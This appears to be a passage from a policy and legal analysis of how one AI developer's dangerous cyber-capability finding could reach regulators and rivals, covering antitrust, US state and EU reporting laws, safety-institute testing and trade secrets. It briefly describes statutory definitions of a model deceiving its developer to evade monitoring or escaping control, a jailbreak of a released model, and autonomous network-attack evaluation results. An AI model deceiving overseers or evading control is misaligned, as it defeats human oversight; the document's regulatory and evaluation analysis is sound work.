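For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI need special protection. Most likewise opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance. One stressed that the agencies would have to answer requests for business review letters promptly. Another worried that if officials excused harm to competition on safety grounds, they would soon hear the same argument for other social goals, and suggested that the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid excusing such harm. At least one was prepared to accept an exemption, reasoning that explicit coordination without clear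 limits could gradually weaken competition.

Just Security regards guidance as useful but insufficient because it cannot stop private lawsuits. This objection is fair, and the recent suit over an alleged slowdown somewhat supports it. But a plaintiff attacking A's warning would still have to show harm to competition, and good guidance would make that harder. Guidance can't adequately protect coordinated delay, because officials can promise not to prosecute an agreement to limit output but can't make it lawful.

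A smaller developer such as C would have the most to fear from an exemption for delays. A and B could agree to hold back any model above a certain capability until it passed tests that they could afford but C could not, and C would lose its chance to catch up. C might not know about the agreement, because the notice to the Justice Department would be secret. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Supporters of the Senate bill can point out that it would also protect small developers that want to share information, and that the companies would have to prove their purpose in court. But C would first need to learn of the agreement and pay for a lawsuit.

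There is therefore a good case for a statute that protects exchanges of test results and methods, and a weaker one for protecting private agreements to pause. Congress could make those agreements less dangerous by limiting them to a short period, requiring an outside body to confirm the finding, and letting affected competitors see at least a summary of the notice. It could also let a regulator order a retest or a temporary pause. A and B would then not need an agreement with each other, and the same order could also cover C.

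## Reporting laws and whether regulators may pass findings on

A regulator can order Developer B to retest in response to Developer A's finding only if it knows about the finding, is allowed to use it, and has authority over B. California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report some events and risks, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no comparable law and mostly makes requests. How widely A's finding could be shared under each regime depends on what A must report, when and to whom, who may receive the report next, and whether the recipient may warn other developers or order them to act.

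### Why A's finding is not an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of the three state laws. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its most urgent duty is to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

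1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

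A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

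A's model may well pose such a risk, but it has only done well in a test. Nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone, so A has no incident to report. The California Legislature seems to have hoped that incident reports would cover new capabilities too. It wrote in its findings that these reports let the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but the definition of an incident does not include the emergence of a capability.

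### The rules side by side

New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and in March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments (New York State Senate, 2026) that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026.

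The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets broad duties, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives developers one way to meet them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the code's safety and security chapter.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must a developer report? | Incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same as California | Same as California, plus redacted audit reports from 2028 | Serious incidents; a Model Report on each model's risks |
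| When? | Incidents within 15 days; summaries every three months | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries every three months | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries every three months | Incidents within days; Model Report before release |
| To whom? | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incidents also to the Attorney General | The European AI Office |
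| Who may receive it next? | Incident reports: legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Incident reports and summaries: other governmental entities | Incident reports: same as California | The AI Office may inform other developers, within confidentiality rules |
| May the recipient alert or bind other developers? | No express power | No express power, but it may add reporting rules | No express power | Code signatories must consider what it sends; the Commission can restrict a model |

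Only large developers have to submit the summaries, and they can propose a different schedule. All three states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's law gives officials the most freedom to share findings with other governments. Its office may forward the internal-use summaries as well as incident reports, and the phrase "other governmental entities" is not limited to bodies in New York. The office may consider trade secrets when it forwards a report, whereas officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" them. A rival company is not a governmental entity, so the clause doesn't authorise sending one developer's summary to another.

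The New York office can also write new rules, including further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It might be able to use this power to require notice whenever a model crosses a capability threshold. Developers might object that the legislature chose to require urgent reports of incidents but not of findings. Even if the rule survived that objection, it would not give the office authority to order a retest.

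Large developers must also file the names of three contacts with New York and Illinois, so officials there would at least know whom to call at B. Neither law expressly forbids a general warning that leaves out everything A submitted, but neither expressly allows one, and A might argue that the warning came from its confidential report.

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and may see unredacted documents. An auditor who worked for both A and B might notice that B's tests omit the step that exposed the capability at A. But the act lets A impose confidentiality on the auditor and has no procedure for passing the observation to B.

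### Developer A in California

Suppose A makes its finding on 1 March and plans to release the model in June, while B plans to release its own model on 1 May. The 15-day deadline does not apply because A has no incident to report.

If A's staff already use the model in their work, A may have to mention the finding in its next quarterly summary to the Office of Emergency Services. The summary covers catastrophic risk from internal use, such as the model attacking an outside system while writing code for A. It does not have to cover what criminals might do with the model after release, or how A elicited the capability. If only A's testers have access to the model, A might reasonably conclude that it has nothing to summarise.

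When the office receives a summary, it must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The clause that lets officials forward incident reports does not mention the summaries, so the office has no express authority to send A's summary to B, or even to a federal agency that could test B's model. From 2027 the office must also produce a yearly report on incidents, but it will contain only anonymised totals and similar information, so it would not include A's finding.

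When A releases its model in June, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. B can read them then, a month after releasing its own model. A may black out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and the elicitation method would probably be among them. If A does not release the model, it does not have to publish anything about it.

A's finding might reach the state sooner in two other ways. The first is through A's own published framework. Large developers must comply with their frameworks, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If A's framework promised to inform the government when a model crossed a threshold, A would have to do so. Companies can avoid this obligation by saying only that they "aim" to inform the government, as Google DeepMind does.

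An employee who works on critical safety risks could also report to the Attorney General or a federal authority. SB 53 protects such employees if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Attorney General may forward the employee's report to the federal government, so the statute allows it to be shared more widely than the company's own quarterly summary.

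Whichever way the finding is reported, only government officials receive it. The Attorney General can sue B for breaking its own framework, making misleading statements or failing to file a required report, but SB 53 gives no official the power to make B retest or pause because of what A found.

### Developer A in the European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act, as summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A serious incident must have led to harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so A's test result again falls outside the definition. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report such a disruption and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to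 the law firm BCLP.

Unlike the state laws, the Code gets test results to the regulator before anyone is harmed, because a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that this report describes the model and how the developer assessed and reduced its systemic risks. A's finding should be included in it. But the deadline depends on A's release date, so in the example the AI Office might receive the report in June, after B's release. If A delayed its model for safety reasons, the report could arrive even later.

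The AI Office might learn of the finding sooner through A's safety framework. Under the Code, a developer must reassess its framework if the capabilities of one of its models change materially in a way that casts doubt on whether the framework is adequate. If A then updated the framework, it would have to record how and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. An alert official could learn from that record that A's old tests had missed something. But A might decide that its framework already covered the new method and needed no update.

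The AI Office could then warn developer B. In a step included by Samwald and colleagues, signatories list possible systemic risks and must take into account relevant information that the AI Office, its panel of independent scientists or certain other bodies send them directly or publish. Of the four regimes, this comes closest to a written channel for getting one developer's finding into another's risk assessment. The AI Act's confidentiality rules, in Article 78, would still limit how much of A's report the AI Office could include in its warning.

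The channel has a practical weakness in A's case. B has to consider the AI Office's information when it decides which risks to examine, but the Code already requires every signatory to examine cyberattacks. B needs to learn instead that its tests are too weak. Under the Code's recitals, developers will often have to use at least the "state of the art", but B can hardly be at fault for omitting a method that only A knows. If the AI Office described the kind of elicitation to B, B would no longer have that excuse.

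If a warning achieved nothing, the European Commission could act against B directly. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, accessing models and recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, so the Office could test B's model itself and might use a method like A's without showing it to B. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require further safeguards or restrict the model.

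The finding thus gets further in Europe than in California, but it could still arrive too late. The AI Act has no procedure for ordering every developer to retest because of one developer's result, so the Commission would have to deal with B and C separately. If C did not offer its model in the EU, the Commission could not use these powers against it. If C sold there but had not signed the Code, it could show compliance another way. The Commission also has a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office. A general warning could go to all the signatories there, although they set up the group to apply the Code consistently rather than to exchange findings.

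### Voluntary review and Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models to the federal government up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the order as going beyond any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry, though it is formally voluntary. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for benchmarking the models.

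Under this order, A would hand over a model rather than report a finding. Government testers might discover the capability, but they could miss it just as B did unless A told them how it had tested. The order does not require B to retest if the testers find something in A's model. By the end of July, the White House had reportedly shown developers a draft of the standards the order called for, but it had not published them.

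The order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, with help from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the cybersecurity agency. The clearinghouse helps federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies find and fix flaws that advanced models have discovered.

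Gold Eagle could be very useful after A's finding, because A could submit the flaws its model had exploited and the owners of the affected software could repair them. B might receive a warning about a flaw in its own software, which would help it defend its systems but would not tell it whether its model could find similar flaws. If the clearinghouse suddenly received reports of many serious flaws, B's staff might guess that a rival had made progress, but they still wouldn't know how to test their own model.

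### The restrictions of June 2026

In June the federal government restricted models from two rival developers. The first case began when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but also develops competing ones. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify cutting off so many users.

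About two weeks after the executive order, the administration imposed export controls on both models. Such controls restrict foreign access, but Anthropic said it could not block foreign users and its own foreign employees in real time, so it removed public access worldwide. White House officials first said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts doubted that any company could guarantee this.

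After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 from 26 June. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the jailbreak, but reserved the right to reconsider.

Near the end of the month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, a new family of models, to a small group of US organisations that it had vetted. OpenAI had not planned this restriction but agreed to it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a leaked memo that this was not the company's preferred way to release a model and that he hoped for a more sustainable arrangement.

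This is the closest federal example of concern about one developer's model leading to a request to another developer. It is weak evidence that a finding was passed between them, because the public accounts give no technical reason for the request to OpenAI. Officials may have reasoned that a model as capable as Anthropic's would pose similar dangers, had test results for GPT-5.6, or simply applied the new review policy to the next major release. The accounts do not show whether officials told OpenAI anything about Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or what evidence they had about those models besides the jailbreak. The jailbreak exploited a weakness in safeguards that OpenAI's models would not necessarily have.

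The legal position was also unclear. Four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department for the legal basis of the export controls, and the company Legion LegalTech sued over the harm to its developers in Canada. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, said the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Amodei accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a clear and fair process based on technical facts.

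Export controls gave officials a fast way to restrict a model, which no state reporting law provides. But they would be a poor way to handle B's model in the running example, because officials could restrict it without first testing whether it had A's capability, and B would not know in advance what test result would end the restriction. Controls on American exports would also not stop a foreign developer from releasing an equivalent model.

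### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. According to Mondaq, it would also give CAISI a statutory basis and direct it to develop voluntary guidelines and standards.

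For three years, the draft federal law would override state laws on AI development, including the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Federal officials would receive incident reports directly, but New York could lose its power to forward internal-use summaries. Unless the federal law also covered test findings, governments might learn less about them than under the state laws.

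Trahan and Obernolte also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that, by the start of December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would override only less strict state laws. It would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. A wider definition of an incident might include A's finding, but a wider reporting duty alone would not let the government warn B.

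Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July. It would create a framework for testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to an Axios account in Lau and colleagues' July review. The testing could expose the capability in B's model without A's help if the testers used strong enough elicitation. The reporting system, like the state laws, would cover incidents, and A would have to choose to use it.

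Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. That would make a pause order easier to carry out, but a regulator would still need the authority to issue one and evidence to support it.

None of these bills had become law by the start of December. A later version could require A to report a threshold finding even if it had no plans to release the model, and let the agency order B and C to retest.

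## AI safety institutes as testers and intermediaries

While Congress considers these bills, the US and British governments test frontier models through AI safety institutes, which rely on agreements with developers. An institute can give a regulator direct evidence about Developer B's model without B having to learn how Developer A tested.

### How institutes get access

The US institute, CAISI, is part of the standards agency NIST. Its first agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI, and MeriTalk dates them to August 2024. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated the first two. The five developers named in these announcements include xAI, which the Frontier Model Forum does not cover.

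Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

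The public description gives much less detail about confidentiality and the use of results. NIST mentions "information-sharing", voluntary product improvements and a clear government understanding of AI capabilities. It does not mention telling one developer about another's results, or using one developer's test method on another's model. The Commerce Department removed the description from its website later in May without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

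UK AISI also gets early access through voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that UK AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, though the minister did not list every model. The institute had already tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Taking the test to each model

An institute acting as a shared auditor could apply developer A's method to developer B's model without showing B the method, then tell the regulator the result and how thorough the test was. A may be more willing to give the institute its method if it knows that B will face the same test.

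Often developer A only has to give the institute a reason to look. The institute can then design its own test and run it on every developer's model, which also avoids the problem of companies setting different thresholds. UK AISI did this in 2026 with a simulated attack on a company network.

### The 32-step network attack

The simulation, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. A model starts without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and take data from a protected database. McFadyen and colleagues write that the institute divides the 32 steps into nine milestones to score partial progress, and gives models a simple agent program with standard hacking tools. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

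In April, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. Both posts also cover "Cooling Tower", a harder simulation involving industrial control systems.

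| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A regulator worried about Mythos Preview would have learned from this that a second company's model could carry out the same attack. UK AISI established this without giving OpenAI any of Anthropic's methods. The comparison was also urgent because, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, GPT-5.5 was already generally available when the first results came out at the end of April, while Mythos Preview was not. According to Digital Today, UK AISI suggested that if better reasoning and autonomy were driving the gains, several more models might soon make similar gains.

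The regulator should not read much into the exact scores. UK AISI first reported two successes for GPT-5.5 and later reported three. In 20 attempts between them, one version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times and the other three. If the two versions were equally capable, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence that the newer version had improved, since the earlier one never completed that simulation.

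Ten failed attempts would not show that a model can't complete the attack, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The average number of steps completed helps, because a model that regularly gets most of the way should be tested again even if it never finishes.

### What the comparison leaves out

The simulated network has no defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but that the test cannot show whether it could attack well-defended ones. A's finding is about unknown flaws in hardened systems. B's model could complete "The Last Ones" without the ability A found, or get stuck elsewhere in the simulation despite having it.

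For example, Mythos Preview failed in its first attempts at "Cooling Tower," but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so those attempts did little to test its skill with industrial equipment.

The scores also depend on how testers draw out a model's abilities. UK AISI expects recent models to do even better with more than 100 million tokens, and testers using a standard agent program would miss a capability like A's, which appears only after further training. The scores were also obtained under test conditions, whereas a customer using the public version of GPT-5.5 would have to get past its safeguards.

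Finally, test results go out of date quickly. The newer version of Mythos Preview was a later stage of the same model, not a new release, and the AI Security Institute warns that such updates can meaningfully change its estimates. If a regulator relies on a clean result from March for a model released in June, the test may have been of a different model.

### Access, restriction and permission to tell

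An institute can't compel a developer to hand over a model. UK AISI faced this limit in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In a letter that month, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported in October that the administration had dropped the request. A British minister was confident about future access but admitted that a country relying on "someone else's technology" could not assume that access would last.

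Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can restrict a model, and even a good test may not influence those who can. In June, before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, CAISI seems to have tested the models, and its director was reportedly briefed on their capabilities. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. UK AISI has no regulatory powers, but it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

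The least visible gap is in permission to share findings. If CAISI finds a dangerous capability in one developer's model, nothing in the public description of its agreements authorises it to warn another developer. Publication can inform other developers when the model's developer and the government allow it, as UK AISI's posts did by showing how Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had performed. But in June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the president's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In early August, the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but it still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News'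 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Better agreements could solve part of this without a new law. A developer could agree in advance to let the institute use its methods on rivals' models and tell those rivals, without naming the source, that a retest is due. The institute would still need B's consent to test B's model. If B refused, a regulator with legal power over B would have to step in, as the European AI Office could.

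### Sharing between governments

The US and British institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing. In late 2024 they jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each ran its own tests, covering biology, hacking and software development, and they published the findings together. The joint evaluations let two governments examine the same unreleased models, but did not pass findings from one developer to another.

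A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began in November 2024 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its founding members were the European Union and nine countries, which included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore but not China.

The network's first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers, and performance in several languages. The second compared how two other models behaved in ten languages. In July 2025 a third exercise looked at AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. The institutes exchanged test questions, settings and results, mainly to learn why the same test can give different results when different testers run it.

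This work would help a British institute judge a clean result from a Japanese one, but it is not a channel for urgent findings. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so no institute had to reveal anything a developer had told it in confidence.

### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced regular talks with China and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI. China's version of the agreement says "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both versions.

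The channel is for incidents, and A's finding is a test result that has harmed nobody. The experts' examples in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* all involve something going wrong, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's websites or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which are serious enough to pass on and probably assign technical staff. President Trump's new AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, which may meet that first requirement on the American side.

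EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on remote access to advanced chips.

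The accompanying talks may be more useful for capability findings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If both governments had comparable tests, each could check its own developers' models after learning only what kind of capability had appeared. But the most valuable practices are elicitation methods, which could help a rival build a capability as well as detect it, so the two governments will probably agree more easily on how to report test results than on how to run the tests.

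### Goodwill, leaks and political control

A developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse a test, or to hand over its model too late for a proper one. In return for access, institutes can offer a clean result that is more convincing than a company's own, and OpenAI has urged the administration to preserve CAISI's role. This incentive may keep the large American developers cooperating in ordinary times, but it is a poor guarantee of cooperation when a retest might delay a major release.

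Leaks are hard to prevent because the institute has to use A's method on B's model. If B sends its model to the institute, a thief could steal it there, perhaps along with A's method. If the model stays on B's computers and the institute sends it requests, B's staff could read them and work out what A did. If the test involves further training, B would see the training data too. The institute could use a secure government facility, or B could agree not to record the test and let an inspector check. Both take time, so it would make sense to arrange them before there is a finding to pass on.

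Political control is the most serious of these worries in the United States. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, and his successor resigned within months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published by La Nación in November, says the institute still has no permanent leader. It is now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the institute more influence and money, both of which it needs. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

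Giving CAISI more influence would help A's finding reach someone who could act on it, but B would have little reason to trust a test that officials might use to punish an unpopular company. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and give it a basis in law, which should make it harder to sideline. Congress could also require CAISI to apply the same test to comparable models and keep a record that a court or congressional committee could inspect.

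A second institute in another country offers some further protection, because a government cannot easily suppress a result that an ally has reproduced. But this works only if the ally can test the model, and in September two American companies reportedly withheld their models from British testers simply because the White House asked.

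## Trade secrets in what developers submit

Developer A may give a regulator its method and still object to what the regulator does with it. Officials could publish A's report, show it to Developer B, or keep it inside the agency and use it to decide how to test B's model. US law treats these acts differently. Internal use needs the least legal authority, provided officials have not promised A not to use the report this way.

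### Which parts of a report are secret

American courts have often defined a trade secret as information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who do not know it. The owner loses this protection by telling people who have no duty to keep the information secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive similarly requires that the information be valuable because it is secret.

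A's exact elicitation method fits both definitions well because A's staff developed it, B would pay for it, and A presumably limits who can see it. Internal test questions and detailed scores often qualify too, since B could learn from them where A's model is strong.

Training data is harder to classify. Margoni and King write in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (2026) that the directive's criteria suit well-defined know-how better than vast collections of material from public sources. In March 2026, a federal court in California considered xAI's challenge to a state law on disclosing training data. The court accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own datasets too generally to win at that early stage (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*). A would have a stronger claim for the small set of security tasks it built for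 its further training than for a general collection of web pages.

The bare fact that A's model crossed a cyber threshold is probably not a trade secret. It describes a danger of the product, and OpenAI has announced the same thing about its own model. A might lose customers over the news, but trade-secret law protects an advantage over competitors, not a product's reputation. A could argue that B would also learn from the news what is achievable. That argument is stronger against disclosing the kind of elicitation A used, although the individual techniques are widely known.

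### The pesticide data

The main US case on using one company's secrets to regulate another is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Companies had to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data before selling it. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data. The law let the EPA consider that data when a competitor applied to register a similar product, which spared the competitor from repeating the tests. It also let the agency publish much of the data. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without the "just compensation" that the Fifth Amendment requires.

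The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. To decide whether the government has taken it, a court looks at the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and whether it upsets the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations". The last factor decided Monsanto's case, and the outcome depended on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted each batch of data.

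| Date of submission | What the pesticide law promised | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about test data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not publish trade secrets, or use them for a competitor without consent | Yes, if compensation did not cover the loss |
| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, then use by others, with payment until year 15; the EPA could publish most safety data | No, if the EPA followed the law |

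Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data. A general criminal law already forbade officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, and she thought Monsanto could reasonably have relied on it. But she distinguished publishing the data from using it inside the agency, since internal use would leave Monsanto's position in foreign markets intact.

Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could not use the Fifth Amendment to stop the EPA and would have to claim compensation afterwards. The government may take property for a public use if it pays, and the Court accepted that avoiding duplicate research and admitting new competitors was a public use.

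### What Monsanto's case means for Developer A

Whether A has a claim for compensation depends more on the terms on which it submits its report than on how secret the report is. If a statute or agreement says beforehand that the regulator may use reports to design tests for other models, A has little basis for complaint when it does. But if officials promise to use the report only for A's model in order to get A's cooperation, A may have a claim if they later use it for other models.

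A would also lose less from the regulator's internal use of its data than Monsanto did. The EPA used Monsanto's data to make registration cheaper for its competitors, whereas the regulator would use A's data to make B do more testing. A would keep its advantage as long as B never saw the method.

A has an argument that Monsanto lacked, because Monsanto received permission to sell pesticides in return for its data, whereas a US developer generally needs no licence to release a model. In 2015 the Supreme Court declined to extend the Monsanto reasoning to raisin growers, partly because it did not consider permission to sell raisins a special government benefit. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2002 that Massachusetts could not make tobacco companies submit secret ingredient lists that the state might then publish. A court might well treat a model that can break into hardened systems more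 like a pesticide than like raisins, but the question is open. These cases pose much less legal risk to a regulator that only uses A's report internally than to one that publishes it.

### When a federal agency may release a report

The criminal law O'Connor had in mind is the Trade Secrets Act, which punishes federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. It covers disclosures made by formal agency decision as well as leaks. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the EPA did not break this law when it considered one company's data in reviewing another's application. Federal testers could therefore use A's method on B's model if the test did not reveal the method to B. To show B the method, they would need A's consent or authority from another law.

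The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including B, request records from a federal agency. Its Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial" information obtained from outside the government. Test results for a product A plans to sell should count as commercial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) illustrates the term's limits with a case in which a court refused to treat the locations of endangered pygmy owls as commercial information. According to the guide, a non-profit's information can also be commercial, which would help the Frontier Model Forum if it submitted reports for its members.

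Courts took decades to settle what "confidential" means. Under the 1974 decision *National Parks*, information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

A dispute about nuclear safety reports changed the rule for voluntary submissions. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that drew on candid comments by plant employees, on condition that the agency not pass them on without the institute's consent. In 1984 an advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), the D.C. Circuit held that information a company submits voluntarily is confidential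 if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The vote was seven to four, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), and the court kept the older test for information that companies had to submit.

If the Forum sent A's result to CAISI on the nuclear institute's terms, outsiders could not obtain it, and CAISI could not pass it to non-members unless the Forum agreed. That condition encourages members to report, but it would also keep the finding from Developer C, which is not a member and is the company that most needs a warning.

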